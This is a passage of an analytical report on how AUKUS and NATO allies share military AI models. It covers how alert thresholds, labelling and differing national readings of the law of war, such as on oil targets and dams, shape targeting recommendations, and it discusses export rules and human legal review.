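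The scheme relies on two ways of training without pooling data. In transfer learning, the partners share a base model trained on non-sensitive data, and each fine-tunes its own copy. In federated learning, each partner trains a copy locally and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Addad and colleagues acknowledge that a shared model can still reveal something about its training data, so they would remove sensitive details such as locations beforehand and encrypt the exchanges.

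Thales thus plans for the buyer's own retraining, which the American programme's rules do not cover. The buyer's freedom has legal limits. Before the export version leaves, the home country expects to understand how it performs and perhaps have it adapted. Export licences may impose strict conditions, and a third country's law may also apply. Thales would also use watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model) and signed records of how the model was trained, partly to protect the authorised end use. These records could help a buyer prove that it had kept to the licence, but they could also reveal what the buyer was training the system to do, so the contract would need to specify who may read them.

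Addad and colleagues work for a company that wants to sell such systems, so their claim that sovereignty and exports are compatible is also a sales argument. They are most specific about protecting data and improving performance. They mention "ethical controls" in the training process and software that puts a system into a safe mode when it breaches its operating limits, but they do not explain whose ethics would apply or who would set the limits when the two countries disagree.

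This gap matters less for the drone system, because both countries want it to tell a tank from a bus. A language model that advises on the use of weapons would be harder to share. If one partner's law allowed a type of mine and the other's banned it, federated learning would combine conflicting changes to the model, and the shared version might state neither country's law correctly. Each partner could correct its own copy in the final round of private training, but it would have to know which answers its ally's data had changed.

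## Models exchanged among the AUKUS militaries

Thales has proposed a way for countries to improve a shared detection model without pooling their secrets. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been exchanging such models since 2023 under AUKUS, a security partnership they announced in September 2021. Pillar I is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026). Pillar II covers other military technology, including undersea warfare, AI and autonomous vehicles.

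The models the partners have publicly described recognise tanks or submarines and do not hold conversations. National priorities still shape them through decisions about what counts as a threat and how readily to raise an alarm. Much of Pillar II is classified, so the evidence comes mainly from announcements by the three governments, which seldom mention failures.

### From drone trials to patrol aircraft

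British and American researchers built an early system for sharing models before Australia joined them. *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*, from the British defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), describes an "AI Toolbox" that they took to Fort Irwin in California in November 2022 and to Salisbury Plain in England four weeks later. They combined data from both countries' drones and ground vehicles, labelled it, and trained models on computers in the field. In England, the team retrained a model at a ground station and sent the new version to drones already in flight.

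The first trial with all three countries took place at Upavon, in Wiltshire, on 28 April 2023. Australian, British and American machines worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets. According to Forces News, the team retrained models to do better on known targets and to recognise new ones, and the equipment at the trial included British Challenger 2 tanks and a former Eastern Bloc armoured vehicle. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, the partners exchanged AI models and jointly retrained models in flight, both for the first time.

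In 2024 the partners moved from finding targets to simulating attacks. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes an exercise in the United States in which a British drone located opposing forces and another drone took detailed pictures. A person with the title "AI officer" checked the result, then authorised an Australian drone to carry out a simulated strike. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI, said the partners could now use "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms". An Australian drone might therefore attack a target picked out by an American model trained on British images. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, Sablon also described collecting data, training and testing a model, and adapting it to an unexpected threat in less than ten hours.

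The project on submarine detection has come closer to routine use. All three countries fly the Boeing P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, so one model can serve all their fleets. Dstl (2023) reported in December 2023 that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. By September 2024, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS statement* (2024), the partners had "demonstrated and deployed" common algorithms on P-8As. They tested new versions against each other in an American exercise in March 2025. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) reports that an Australian P-8A first flew with the AI in July 2025, during the exercise Talisman Sabre.

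The UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026), a written answer to Parliament on 10 June, says that the algorithms are "planned to be flown on our P8 aircraft in the future". A note from the Royal Australian Air Force confirms that they had not yet reached British P-8s. In the meantime, Britain receives data and lessons from its partners' flights. British scientists supplied the algorithms for the first American flights, but the Royal Air Force now depends on results from other forces, presumably produced with those forces' settings.

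The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026) mentions early versions of a three-country AI Toolbox for training, retraining and sharing models. In June 2026, soldiers from the three countries programmed drone swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). In October, the partners tested autonomous vessels off Southern California (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026).

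### What the model does with sonobuoy data

A sonobuoy is a floating listening device that an aircraft drops into the sea. An underwater microphone hangs below it, and a radio sends the sound to the crew. A patrol may have many buoys in the water at once, and they pick up merchant ships, fishing boats, whales and rain as well as submarines.

The partners have not published the design of their algorithms, but software of this type usually cuts sound into short pieces and measures how loud each piece is at each frequency. Engines, pumps and propellers produce steady tones, which appear as lines on a chart of frequency against time. Developers typically train a model on recordings that analysts have labelled, and the model then scores each new sound by how closely it resembles a submarine's. If the score is above a threshold, the crew gets an alert.

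Captain Adam Allica, who leads Australia's military side of the project, said that the AUKUS models "collect, analyse and classify undersea data" so that crews can find and identify adversaries faster than people could alone. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who works on responsible AI for the Australian air force, called the AI "a helper, not a decider". That fairly describes who has authority on the aircraft, but a busy crew may never examine a sound that stays below the threshold, so where that threshold is set influences their decisions.

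### How national priorities enter a detection model

Countries can differ as early as the labelling of training data. Suppose analysts from two navies hear the same faint recording. One works under rules that favour caution and labels it "possible submarine", while the other needs stronger evidence and labels it "unknown". A model trained on both countries' labels will learn a mixture of the two rules, and neither navy will have chosen that mixture.

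Developers also decide what the model should look for. Nicolas Groffman, a lawyer at a defence company, writes that "sensors follow threat priorities" and that algorithms detect some patterns more readily than others. Britain, for example, has accused Russia of surveying undersea cables near its coast, so the Royal Navy might want alerts about survey ships. If the developers labelled every surface ship as background noise in the training data, the model will give survey ships low scores. Lowering the alert threshold would also produce alerts about ferries and trawlers, so the British would have to relabel the recordings and retrain the model.

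The threshold is easier to change and needs no retraining. It puts a country's priorities into effect, so it is part of the model's value specification, just as written rules are part of a chatbot's.

### One model with two thresholds

In a hypothetical example, Partner A and Partner B run identical copies of a model on the same 1,000 sounds. The model scores each sound from 0 to 100. Later analysis shows that 20 of the sounds came from submarines and 980 did not.

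| Score | Submarines | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 8 | 5 |
| 70–89 | 6 | 25 |
| 50–69 | 4 | 120 |
| 0–49 | 2 | 830 |

Partner A has missile submarines to protect and plenty of crews, so it asks for an alert at 50 or above. Partner B has few aircraft and patrols crowded waters, where chasing the wrong contact could cause a diplomatic incident, so it sets its threshold at 70.

| Result | Partner A (threshold 50) | Partner B (threshold 70) |
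|---|---|---|
| Submarines found | 18 | 14 |
| Submarines missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 150 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are submarines | 11 per cent | 32 per cent |

Neither partner has made a mistake. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 finds four more submarines but adds 120 false alarms, or 30 for each extra submarine. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a country considers a missed submarine more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

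Suppose Partner A considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Its weighted error total is 2 × 50 + 150 = 250 at a threshold of 50 and 6 × 50 + 30 = 330 at a threshold of 70. If Partner B considers a miss only 10 times as bad, its totals are 170 at the lower threshold and 90 at the higher one. Each partner has chosen the better threshold for its own priorities. A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but it would not settle how to weigh misses against false alarms.

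The difference means that if Partner B shares only its alerts, Partner A will not learn of four submarines that its own settings would have caught. Sharing the scores would solve this, because Partner A could apply its own threshold. Groffman similarly recommends that countries that cannot receive raw data still get confidence levels and a way to question an assessment. This matters for Britain while it relies on its partners' flights, and the ministry has not said whether Britain receives scores or only conclusions.

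Retraining can also change a country's policy by accident. Suppose an update raised every score below 80 by 20 points. Partner B's threshold of 70 would then let through everything that used to score 50 or more. Its false alarms would rise from 30 to 150, although nobody in its navy had decided to accept more. Each partner therefore needs to test its threshold on its own recordings after every update.

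A false alarm at sea usually wastes fuel and flying time, but when a model picks out vehicles for a strike, a false alarm may be a civilian lorry, so the person who checks it matters much more.

### Three policies on human judgement

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the partners' published policies on how much control people must have over the use of force.

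| Country | Policy | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), with a wider defence policy on AI | "appropriate human oversight"; the wider policy adds "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Australia | Defence AI policy of March 2026 | Lawful use, values-based principles and "proportionate controls"; no published standard yet for a commander acting on an AI recommendation |

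The American directive requires developers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise judgement, but this does not mean a person must approve each target. Britain's term, "control", sounds stricter, but the qualifier "context-appropriate" lets the ministry decide how much human involvement a given situation needs. In *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, which announced the results of the 2024 trial, the British government promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control" on behalf of AUKUS as a whole. That wording is much closer to Britain's policy than to the American directive.

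In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" at international talks on autonomous weapons. Australia did not join them and has instead co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain. An article in The Cove describes the allied policies as "siblings" that share basic legal tests but differ in the procedures, training and records they imply.

The article gives the example of an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that a partner's model has recommended, and who asks a legal adviser whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. According to the author, Australian commanders in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. This is one writer's professional opinion, without figures to back it, but it fits how the partners share models. If an ally's engineers have chosen the labels and the threshold,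 an officer who wants to apply a national standard has to do so in the seconds after the recommendation appears.

The P-8A algorithms would probably satisfy all three policies, because a trained crew considers each alert. Either threshold in the constructed example would probably satisfy them too, although one produces five times as many false alarms as the other. Similar policy wording therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour from the aircraft.

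### Who reviews a shared model

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia and Britain to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Each country carries out its own review, and the partners have not publicly named a joint body that approves a model for all three. Their senior officers run a joint council, described in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023), but its job is to agree on what the forces need.

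Lawyers could disagree about whether Article 36 covers a detection model. Software that highlights a sound is not a weapon, but a crew may drop a torpedo because of it. Australia's policy commits the department to a review when it acquires a system. The Cove reports an academic debate about whether AI that advises on targets needs another review after developers update, retrain or replace the model. The article calls for the department to define what would trigger a new review, and cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic as an example of a supplier changing while the rules are still being written.

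Few legal reviews could keep pace with an AUKUS model that engineers can retrain in ten hours, let alone during a flight. Lawyers could approve some changes in advance, such as retraining on new pictures of a tank that the model already recognises. The model would need a new review if engineers added a new type of target or if its rate of false alarms rose on a fixed set of test data.

Technical checks have made more visible progress than legal ones. The British and American toolbox team wrote model cards, short documents describing an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses and the risks of using it outside its planned purpose. Another answer to Parliament, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), summarises the partners' 2024 agreement on AI and autonomy, which includes evaluating how dependable autonomous systems are. A dependable model could still reflect another country's priorities,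 so the cards would be more useful to an ally if they also listed the labelling rules and the thresholds the developers used in testing.

The Cove suggests habits that a unit could adopt without waiting for new doctrine. Staff would flag any recommendation from a model that was supplied by a partner, recently updated, or trained on data of unknown origin. The flag would require extra records and could prompt a review afterwards, but it would not stop a strike. A legal officer would also ask whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the model reflects. These checks would catch some conflicts over targets that a model recommends, but not over a target that it never reported because the target scored just below a partner's threshold.

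### Which exemptions let a model cross borders

A model trained for military use can fall under arms export controls, as other military software does. Until recently, a company would often have needed a licence to send one from the United States to an ally. Since September 2024, most defence goods, technology and services have been able to move among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States without individual licences. The American exemption, published in the eCFR as *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, covers transfers between eligible parties in those countries. Britain issued a matching general licence, and Australia changed its export law.

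British and Australian companies have to enrol as authorised users, and more than 700 organisations have done so. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* notes that the American rule of December 2025 made explicit that government departments qualify too, which is useful when a state laboratory such as Dstl sends a model. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* reports that Australians have given notice of nearly 2,500 planned transfers, though it does not count AI models separately.

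The exemption does not cover items on the Excluded Technology List. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the US State Department found that about 18 per cent of relevant requests in a sample period fell outside the exemption because of the list. The list includes classified payloads for underwater drones, and in May 2026 the partners chose underwater drone payloads as their first major Pillar II project. A submarine-detection model inside such a payload might still need a licence. In the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*, the ministers promised to narrow the list, but they had not published a change by the beginning of June.

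These rules make a shared model easier to obtain, but none of them requires the sender to describe the model's labels or thresholds, so the recipient has to find out whose priorities are in it. The rules also distinguish sharply between members and other countries. Australia tightened its controls on sensitive transfers to other countries when it relaxed them for its two partners. Japan has worked with AUKUS on underwater communications, but it would normally need separate permission to receive a model that the three members had trained together.

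### A model trained on "Australian Eyes Only" data

Permission to export a model does not settle what happens to the secrets in its training data. Australia marks some documents AUSTEO ("Australian Eyes Only") to restrict them to Australian personnel. *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, a Lowy Institute article from September 2026, describes a hypothetical defence model that Australia has improved with years of AUSTEO intelligence. The files keep their marking, and officials can still control who reads them. But the model may now be better at recognising an adversary's submarine, and the marking on the files does not determine who controls that skill.

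Suppose an Australian aircraft records a submarine that Australia's allies have rarely heard. The navy uses the AUSTEO recordings to retrain the shared model, and the United States asks for the new version.

Australia could mark the weights AUSTEO as well. That would protect the recordings, but if every partner did the same with its own secrets, the partners would stop exchanging improved models. They would return to three separate models, which AUKUS set out to avoid.

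If Australia releases the weights, the Americans gain the skill without seeing the recordings. They may still learn something secret. If the new version scores much higher than the old one on their own few recordings of the submarine, they could infer that Australia had recorded it too.

Australia could instead keep the weights and share only the alerts. The Americans would then depend on Australia's threshold for issuing an alert. Over time, they could also train their own model to reproduce the alerts, so withholding the weights would slow the transfer of the skill but might not prevent it.

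The most practical arrangement is probably a common version, trained only on data that all three countries have agreed to release, and a national version for each country's secrets. Thales proposes a similar arrangement for its export customers. The partners would need to keep the versions separate from the start, because the influence of particular recordings is hard to remove from a model after training. The common version would also be weaker against the targets that each country knows best.

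The Lowy article describes an Australian application that combines an American commercial base model with Australian data, Australian servers and updates from Anthropic. Anthropic might replace the base model within six months. Australia would then have to train the successor on its secret data and recheck the thresholds, if it still had access.

### The F-35 as a precedent

The Lowy Institute compares this problem with the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly. The aircraft relies on mission data, files that help its computers recognise radars and other threats, and military staff have to keep updating them. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce this data for their aircraft. This gives them some control over what their F-35s treat as a threat, though they do not control the American software that uses the files.

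A country can keep control of its mission data more easily than of what a trained model has learned. An entry describing a particular radar is separate from the aircraft's main software, so a country can in principle correct it or withhold it from an ally. A neural network has no such entry for a particular submarine, because training spreads what it learns across many weights that also affect how it recognizes other sounds.

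Thresholds and lists of targets of interest are more like mission data. Each navy could keep them in a small file and load it alongside the common model, and staff in a shared laboratory could test each combination of file and model before it flew. Britain could then prepare its settings before the algorithms reach its P-8s. Partners still could not use the laboratory to undo the labelling choices already trained into the common model. The laboratory would also have to work much faster than its F-35 counterpart, since a new version of the model could be ready in less than ten hours.

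## NATO's common principles and its members' different laws of war

The three AUKUS partners each have their own policy on military AI. NATO's 32 members share six principles for its use, which the alliance adopted in 2021, but they are bound by different treaties and interpret some common rules differently. A model that helps choose targets could therefore comply with all six principles and still recommend an attack that one ally considers lawful and another unlawful.

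### What the six principles require

NATO published its Principles of Responsible Use as part of its AI strategy. Members commit to following them throughout the life of a military AI application.

| Principle | What members commit to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Following national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility |
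| Explainability and traceability | AI that people can understand and review, with checks by NATO, the member state or both |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, and testing for as long as the system is in service |
| Governability | The ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data |

The strategy is a policy document, and its principles do not override any member's existing obligations. The words "as applicable" leave each member under its own law, which is how NATO has long worked. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (Hill, 2020) quotes an earlier description of this practice, that NATO expects participating states to act lawfully "within the legal framework applicable to them". Two members can therefore follow the lawfulness principle and reach opposite conclusions about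 the same target.

Hill, who was NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, warned of this problem before the principles existed. Several members' AI strategies already used similar terms, such as responsibility and human control, but he doubted members would agree on how to apply them to a particular military use.

NATO explains its principle on bias as protection against bias based on individual traits, such as gender or ethnicity. A model that consistently preferred one member's reading of the law of war would have a different kind of bias, which the strategy does not discuss.

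### The Review Board and the 2026 digital strategy

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes practical guides, and the leaders of AI projects in NATO organisations periodically assess their own compliance. Members may use the guides at home but don't have to.

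The board's main task is to develop a certification standard. NATO (2023) announced that work began in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the target date. NATO designed it as a process standard, so it concerns how a team develops and manages a system more than what the system recommends. NATO's own organisations must comply once the board issues the standard, but the board can only advise on models that members' forces use under national command.

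NATO's 2026 *Alliance Digital Strategy* has more force. Members are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it in their own activities, but they must follow it when they join the shared computer networks for a NATO-led operation. The strategy aims to speed up the use of AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles, wording that is weaker than the 2021 commitment.

It also calls for consistent data labelling, mainly so that allies can share files securely and control access to them. Such labelling would help a Dutch system accept a Polish file, but it would not ensure that Dutch and Polish analysts labelled a lorry in a satellite picture the same way or agreed on whether their forces could lawfully attack it.

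### Where members' laws of war diverge

Legal interoperability is the ability of allied forces to operate together even though their legal obligations differ. Goddard (2017), a barrister in the Royal Navy, notes that lawyers often define it as managing those differences, but he thinks the challenge is more fundamental.

*The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, 2024), by West Point law professor Michael Schmitt, describes the main differences. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members that have not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains most of the treaty rules on how states may fight one another. The United States accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, but it rejects some and interprets others in its own way.

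| Subject | United States | Allies with stricter or different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that fund the enemy's war effort | Can be military objectives | Usually civilian objects |
| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | Ordinary rules on civilian harm, with extra precautions where appropriate | Special protection if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses |
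| Anti-personnel mines | Lawful, with restrictions | Banned by the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Lawful, with restrictions | Banned by a convention of 2008 |
| Members of a hostile armed group | Membership is enough to make someone a target | Some states also require a continuous combat role |
| Mercenaries | Same rights as other fighters who meet the usual conditions | Protocol I denies them prisoner-of-war status |

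The United States usually has the more permissive rule, but the last row is an exception. Schmitt also points out that the other allies differ among themselves and that the United States is rarely alone in its position.

These positions can change quickly. When Schmitt wrote in October 2024, American policy barred the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, so the United States differed little in practice from the treaty's parties. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Hegseth rescinded this policy in December 2025 and ordered a new one that would let senior commanders decide where to use some types of mine. The Department of War argued in a memo that mines help American forces stop a larger enemy with fewer soldiers.

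Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty in the same month because of the threat from Russia, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Five European allies have therefore moved closer to the American position. Schmitt's guide was accurate when he wrote it, but a model trained on it would have been wrong about American policy little more than a year later.

### Ten proposed targets under two readings

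Under Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States accepts this wording.

The disagreement concerns the first condition. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* includes objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil that a government exports to pay for the war. American lawyers argue that sparing such assets can prolong a war and so kill more civilians. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* reports that most states and commentators reject this reading. They object that almost any productive business could be said to sustain a war. The military benefit of cutting revenue is also uncertain, because it depends on markets and on how the enemy's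 government spends its money.

The issue has arisen in real campaigns. The US-led coalition against Islamic State destroyed 116 tanker trucks in eastern Syria in an operation to cut the group's oil income, according to the Department of War's *OIR Spokesman*. According to Sajjadian and Leber's *In the War with Iran, Targeting Energy Infrastructure Has Outsized Impact* (2026), American and Iranian officials both treat refineries and pipelines as acceptable targets for putting pressure on the other side.

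To see what this means for a model, suppose a coalition has ten proposed targets. Six are military or directly support military action: a radar, an artillery battery, an ammunition depot, a drone factory, a bridge that carries army supplies, and a command post in an inhabited block of flats. Three are oil assets: an export terminal, a pipeline leading to it, and a pumping station. They supply no fuel to the enemy's forces, but their income helps pay for the war. The last is a dam that stands above a town and powers a military headquarters.

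One model follows the US manual. The other follows the narrower reading of a state that has joined Protocol I.

| Proposed targets | US manual | Protocol party's narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Six military or directly supporting | Military objectives | Military objectives |
| Three oil assets | Military objectives, because they sustain the war | Civilian objects, so no attack is allowed |
| One dam | Military objective, subject to the ordinary rules on civilian harm | Military objective, but specially protected because a flood could kill many people |
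| Number that could still be lawful to attack | 10 | 6 |

Before striking anything on these lists, both countries must still apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as choosing a different weapon or time of day.

Suppose lawyers from both countries conclude that attacking the command post would kill too many residents. The American lawyers also conclude that flooding the town would be excessive if the only gain was cutting power to a headquarters that has its own generators. The American list falls to eight and the partner's to five. The countries now agree on the dam, though for different reasons, and disagree only about the oil.

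They might stop agreeing about the dam if its turbines powered a base from which the enemy was launching missiles at cities. The American lawyers might decide that the larger military advantage justified the risk of a flood. Under Protocol I, lawyers first have to ask whether civilian losses would be severe. If so, the dam stays protected however large the military advantage, except in very narrow circumstances.

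New intelligence can also remove a disagreement. If the pipeline turned out to supply a tank division, it would be a military objective under either reading, even if most of its oil went abroad. But that finding would not make the terminal or the pumping station one, because the law requires each object to be assessed separately. Just Security gives the example of a fuel depot where only some of the storage tanks hold military fuel, so only those can be military objectives. A model that gave one answer for "oil infrastructure" would be wrong under both countries' law.

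### Three rules for one shared model

The coalition could set the shared model to follow the rule of its most restrictive partner. Everyone would get the list of five targets, and no pilot would receive a target that their own country's law forbids. The United States would give up three strikes that it considers lawful and possibly useful for ending the war sooner. One partner could also block strikes it had no part in, and the list could shrink again whenever another country joined. American planners would probably keep a second model for the three excluded targets, which would defeat the purpose of sharing one.

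This rule is also hard to write because no country is the strictest on every subject. The United States would set the standard for the treatment of mercenaries, and a Protocol party for dams. The coalition's lawyers would have to compare the members' positions subject by subject, and would sometimes disagree about which position protects civilians better.

The coalition could instead use the supplier's rule. If the model came from the United States, everyone would get the list of eight. This is the cheapest choice, because the coalition would build, test and update only one version. It could also happen by default, if an ally used a model tuned to US doctrine without changing it. But a partner's pilot might then be sent to bomb the export terminal, which the partner's law treats as a civilian object. The partner would be responsible for the attack, whatever the software had recommended. If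 the supplier were European, American planners might never learn that the model had left out three targets.

The last option is a separate profile for each country. The shared model would set out the facts about each object, such as who uses it, for what, and how many civilians are nearby. Each country's rules would then sort the targets. American planners would see eight possible strikes and the partner's planners would see five, and the coalition could assign the oil targets to American aircraft.

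Profiles would be expensive to maintain. NATO might need as many as 32, and each would need new tests after a change in national law. In December 2025, the changes on mines would have affected the American, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian profiles. Some governments also prefer to keep their legal positions vague or secret, but software needs a definite answer. The facts may not be neutral either. An analyst who labels the export terminal "enemy logistics" makes the American conclusion more likely, and training on such labels would bias every country's version the same way.

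A profile would also have to cover help to others. A partner that will not bomb the terminal may still be asked to refuel the American aircraft or supply pictures of the site. *Closer to home*, an article in the Red Cross's law journal, explains that a state can be responsible for assisting another state's unlawful act, and that the Geneva Conventions forbid states to encourage or assist violations. If the partner considers the attack on the terminal unlawful, its refuelling crews may be at legal risk.

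Several parties to the Ottawa Treaty, including Britain and Canada, have declared that their forces may give indirect support to partners that use mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows joint operations with countries that use these weapons, but a party may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. For every target, each profile therefore needs to cover at least whether the country's forces may attack it and what help they may give if an ally does.

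Despite these drawbacks, separate profiles are the best of the three options for advice on targets, because they match NATO's practice of leaving each state under its own law. Keeping the rules outside the model's weights would also let a government change them without retraining the model. For a tool that plans fuel deliveries, where national laws rarely conflict, a single common version would be enough.

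### How coalitions handle the differences now

Coalitions dealt with such disagreements long before they used AI. When a government joins an operation, it may state national caveats, which are limits on what its forces may do. These might rule out certain weapons, regions or types of target. The coalition's commander then plans within these limits.

Countries cannot write caveats to cover every target, so each also appoints an officer who can refuse a particular mission on its behalf, which is known as playing the "red card". Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University, describes the red-card holder as an officer who works with a team of legal and intelligence experts to keep the country's forces within their national mandate. In the ten-target example, the partner's red-card holder would refuse to let the partner's aircraft attack the export terminal, but the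 commander could give the mission to American aircraft instead.

Allies can divide other tasks in the same way. Schmitt reports that some partners have held prisoners in their own facilities because handing them to US forces might have broken the partners' legal obligations. These arrangements let the operation continue but take up staff and equipment that could be used elsewhere.

Legal advisers are involved throughout NATO targeting. According to a presentation by Durhin (2021), they help draft rules of engagement, work with intelligence staff, advise on weapons, sit on the boards that review targets, and follow up after an attack, but the commander makes the decisions. Durhin lists advisers' dual roles as a difficulty. An adviser who works for both NATO and their own country may have to apply that country's caveats or act as its red-card holder.

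Allies also reserve the right to depart from common procedures. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint doctrine on targeting, includes an American reservation. The United States defines "target" less broadly than NATO does, so it reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. A developer who trained a model on the main text without the reservations would get inaccurate descriptions of how NATO's largest member operates.

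### What survives when a model gives the advice

Caveats can still apply if someone turns them into rules that the software follows. But governments usually write them for experienced officers, who can telephone the capital when a case is unclear. A model has to be set up to flag such cases for a person. The caveat must also apply early enough. If a model ranks targets by how much income their destruction would cost the enemy, and the forbidden ones are removed only at the end, the partner still gets a list based on another country's priorities.

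The red card depends on what its holder can see. If the model presents the export terminal only as a "high-value logistics target" with a score of 92, the officer may not realise that the recommendation depends on the American reading of the law, and may approve it. The model should therefore display the legal basis for each target, for example "military objective only because it funds the war". The red card also can't correct omissions, because if the model removes the drone factory by mistake, nobody will see it and object.

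Reliable national profiles may make it easier to divide labour among allies, because software could quickly match each target with forces that may lawfully attack it. But it might do so without anyone considering what the choice implies. If a party to the cluster-munitions convention set up a tool that automatically sent some targets to an American unit armed only with cluster munitions, lawyers could dispute whether that amounted to an express request to use them. The tool might also send every controversial target to the country with the loosest rules, and that country's partners might stop asking whether the attacks were justified.

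Legal advice is the hardest of these safeguards to keep at high speed. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If a lawyer spent only five minutes on each, a day's targets would take 250 hours to review, which would require more than 30 lawyers on eight-hour shifts. Forces do not attack every target they identify, so the real need would be smaller. But a headquarters with a handful of lawyers would have to let the model sort the easy cases from the difficult ones, which is itself a legal judgement.

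A lawyer can be asked how sure they are, what would change their mind and whose law they applied. A model can produce answers to these questions too, but its answers may not match what determined its recommendation. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that decision-support systems are changing how armed forces choose targets but have received much less attention than autonomous weapons.

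The independence of the human lawyers also matters. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers without publicly alleging misconduct, and for abolishing teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. If this has weakened American legal oversight, as the organisation argues, allies have more reason to check an American targeting tool themselves, because they can no longer assume that lawyers they know and trust have examined every rule in it.

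### Two models that contradict each other

Allied models may also give conflicting accounts of the facts. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports a warning by Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, at a Denver conference in May 2026. In his hypothetical scenario, two members each train a national model on their own satellite pictures, with their own labelling conventions and priorities, and then send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence?"

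The scenario can apply to the pipeline from the ten-target example. One country's model identifies the lorries at the end of the pipeline as military fuel tankers, and the other's identifies them as civilian. If they are military, the pipeline supplies the army and is a military objective under both readings of the law. If they are civilian, it is a military objective only under the American reading. The partner's decision to take part would then depend on which model was right.

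The commander needs to know why the models disagree. The models may have used pictures from different days, in which case new pictures could resolve the disagreement. Or, as in the submarine examples, the countries may label doubtful cases differently or report at different thresholds. Sharing scores would deal with the different thresholds, but the countries would need a common definition for the labels.

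Lynch wants NATO to agree on standards in three areas. Members would document how they trained their models, including the data and assumptions they used. They would label each intelligence product with the name of the model that produced it. They would also agree on how much confidence a commander needs before acting, which could vary with the situation. Sixty per cent confidence may justify sending a drone for a closer look but not dropping a bomb.

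Marking products with their source would also help when models agree. If two countries had adapted the same base model, or bought the same company's pictures, both might call the lorries military because of the same mistake, and the second report would not be independent confirmation of the first. Confidence figures may not be comparable either, because one model's "80 per cent" may be right four times out of five and another's only three times out of five. The countries would have to test both models on the same pictures before a commander could compare the figures.

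Lynch thinks the next three years will determine whether NATO agrees on such standards before the technology outpaces them. He expects governance to matter more than further technical capability. The task is large because NATO has 32 national classification systems, and commercial satellite images still reach its intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds". Governments may also hesitate to document their training data in detail because the record could reveal what their satellites can see.

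His proposals concern intelligence and would not settle the dispute over oil. A report could correctly identify its model, data and confidence and still recommend the export terminal as a target without mentioning that most allies would consider it civilian. Adding the legal reading to the required documentation would be a small change that would give red-card holders the information they need.

### How manageable the differences are

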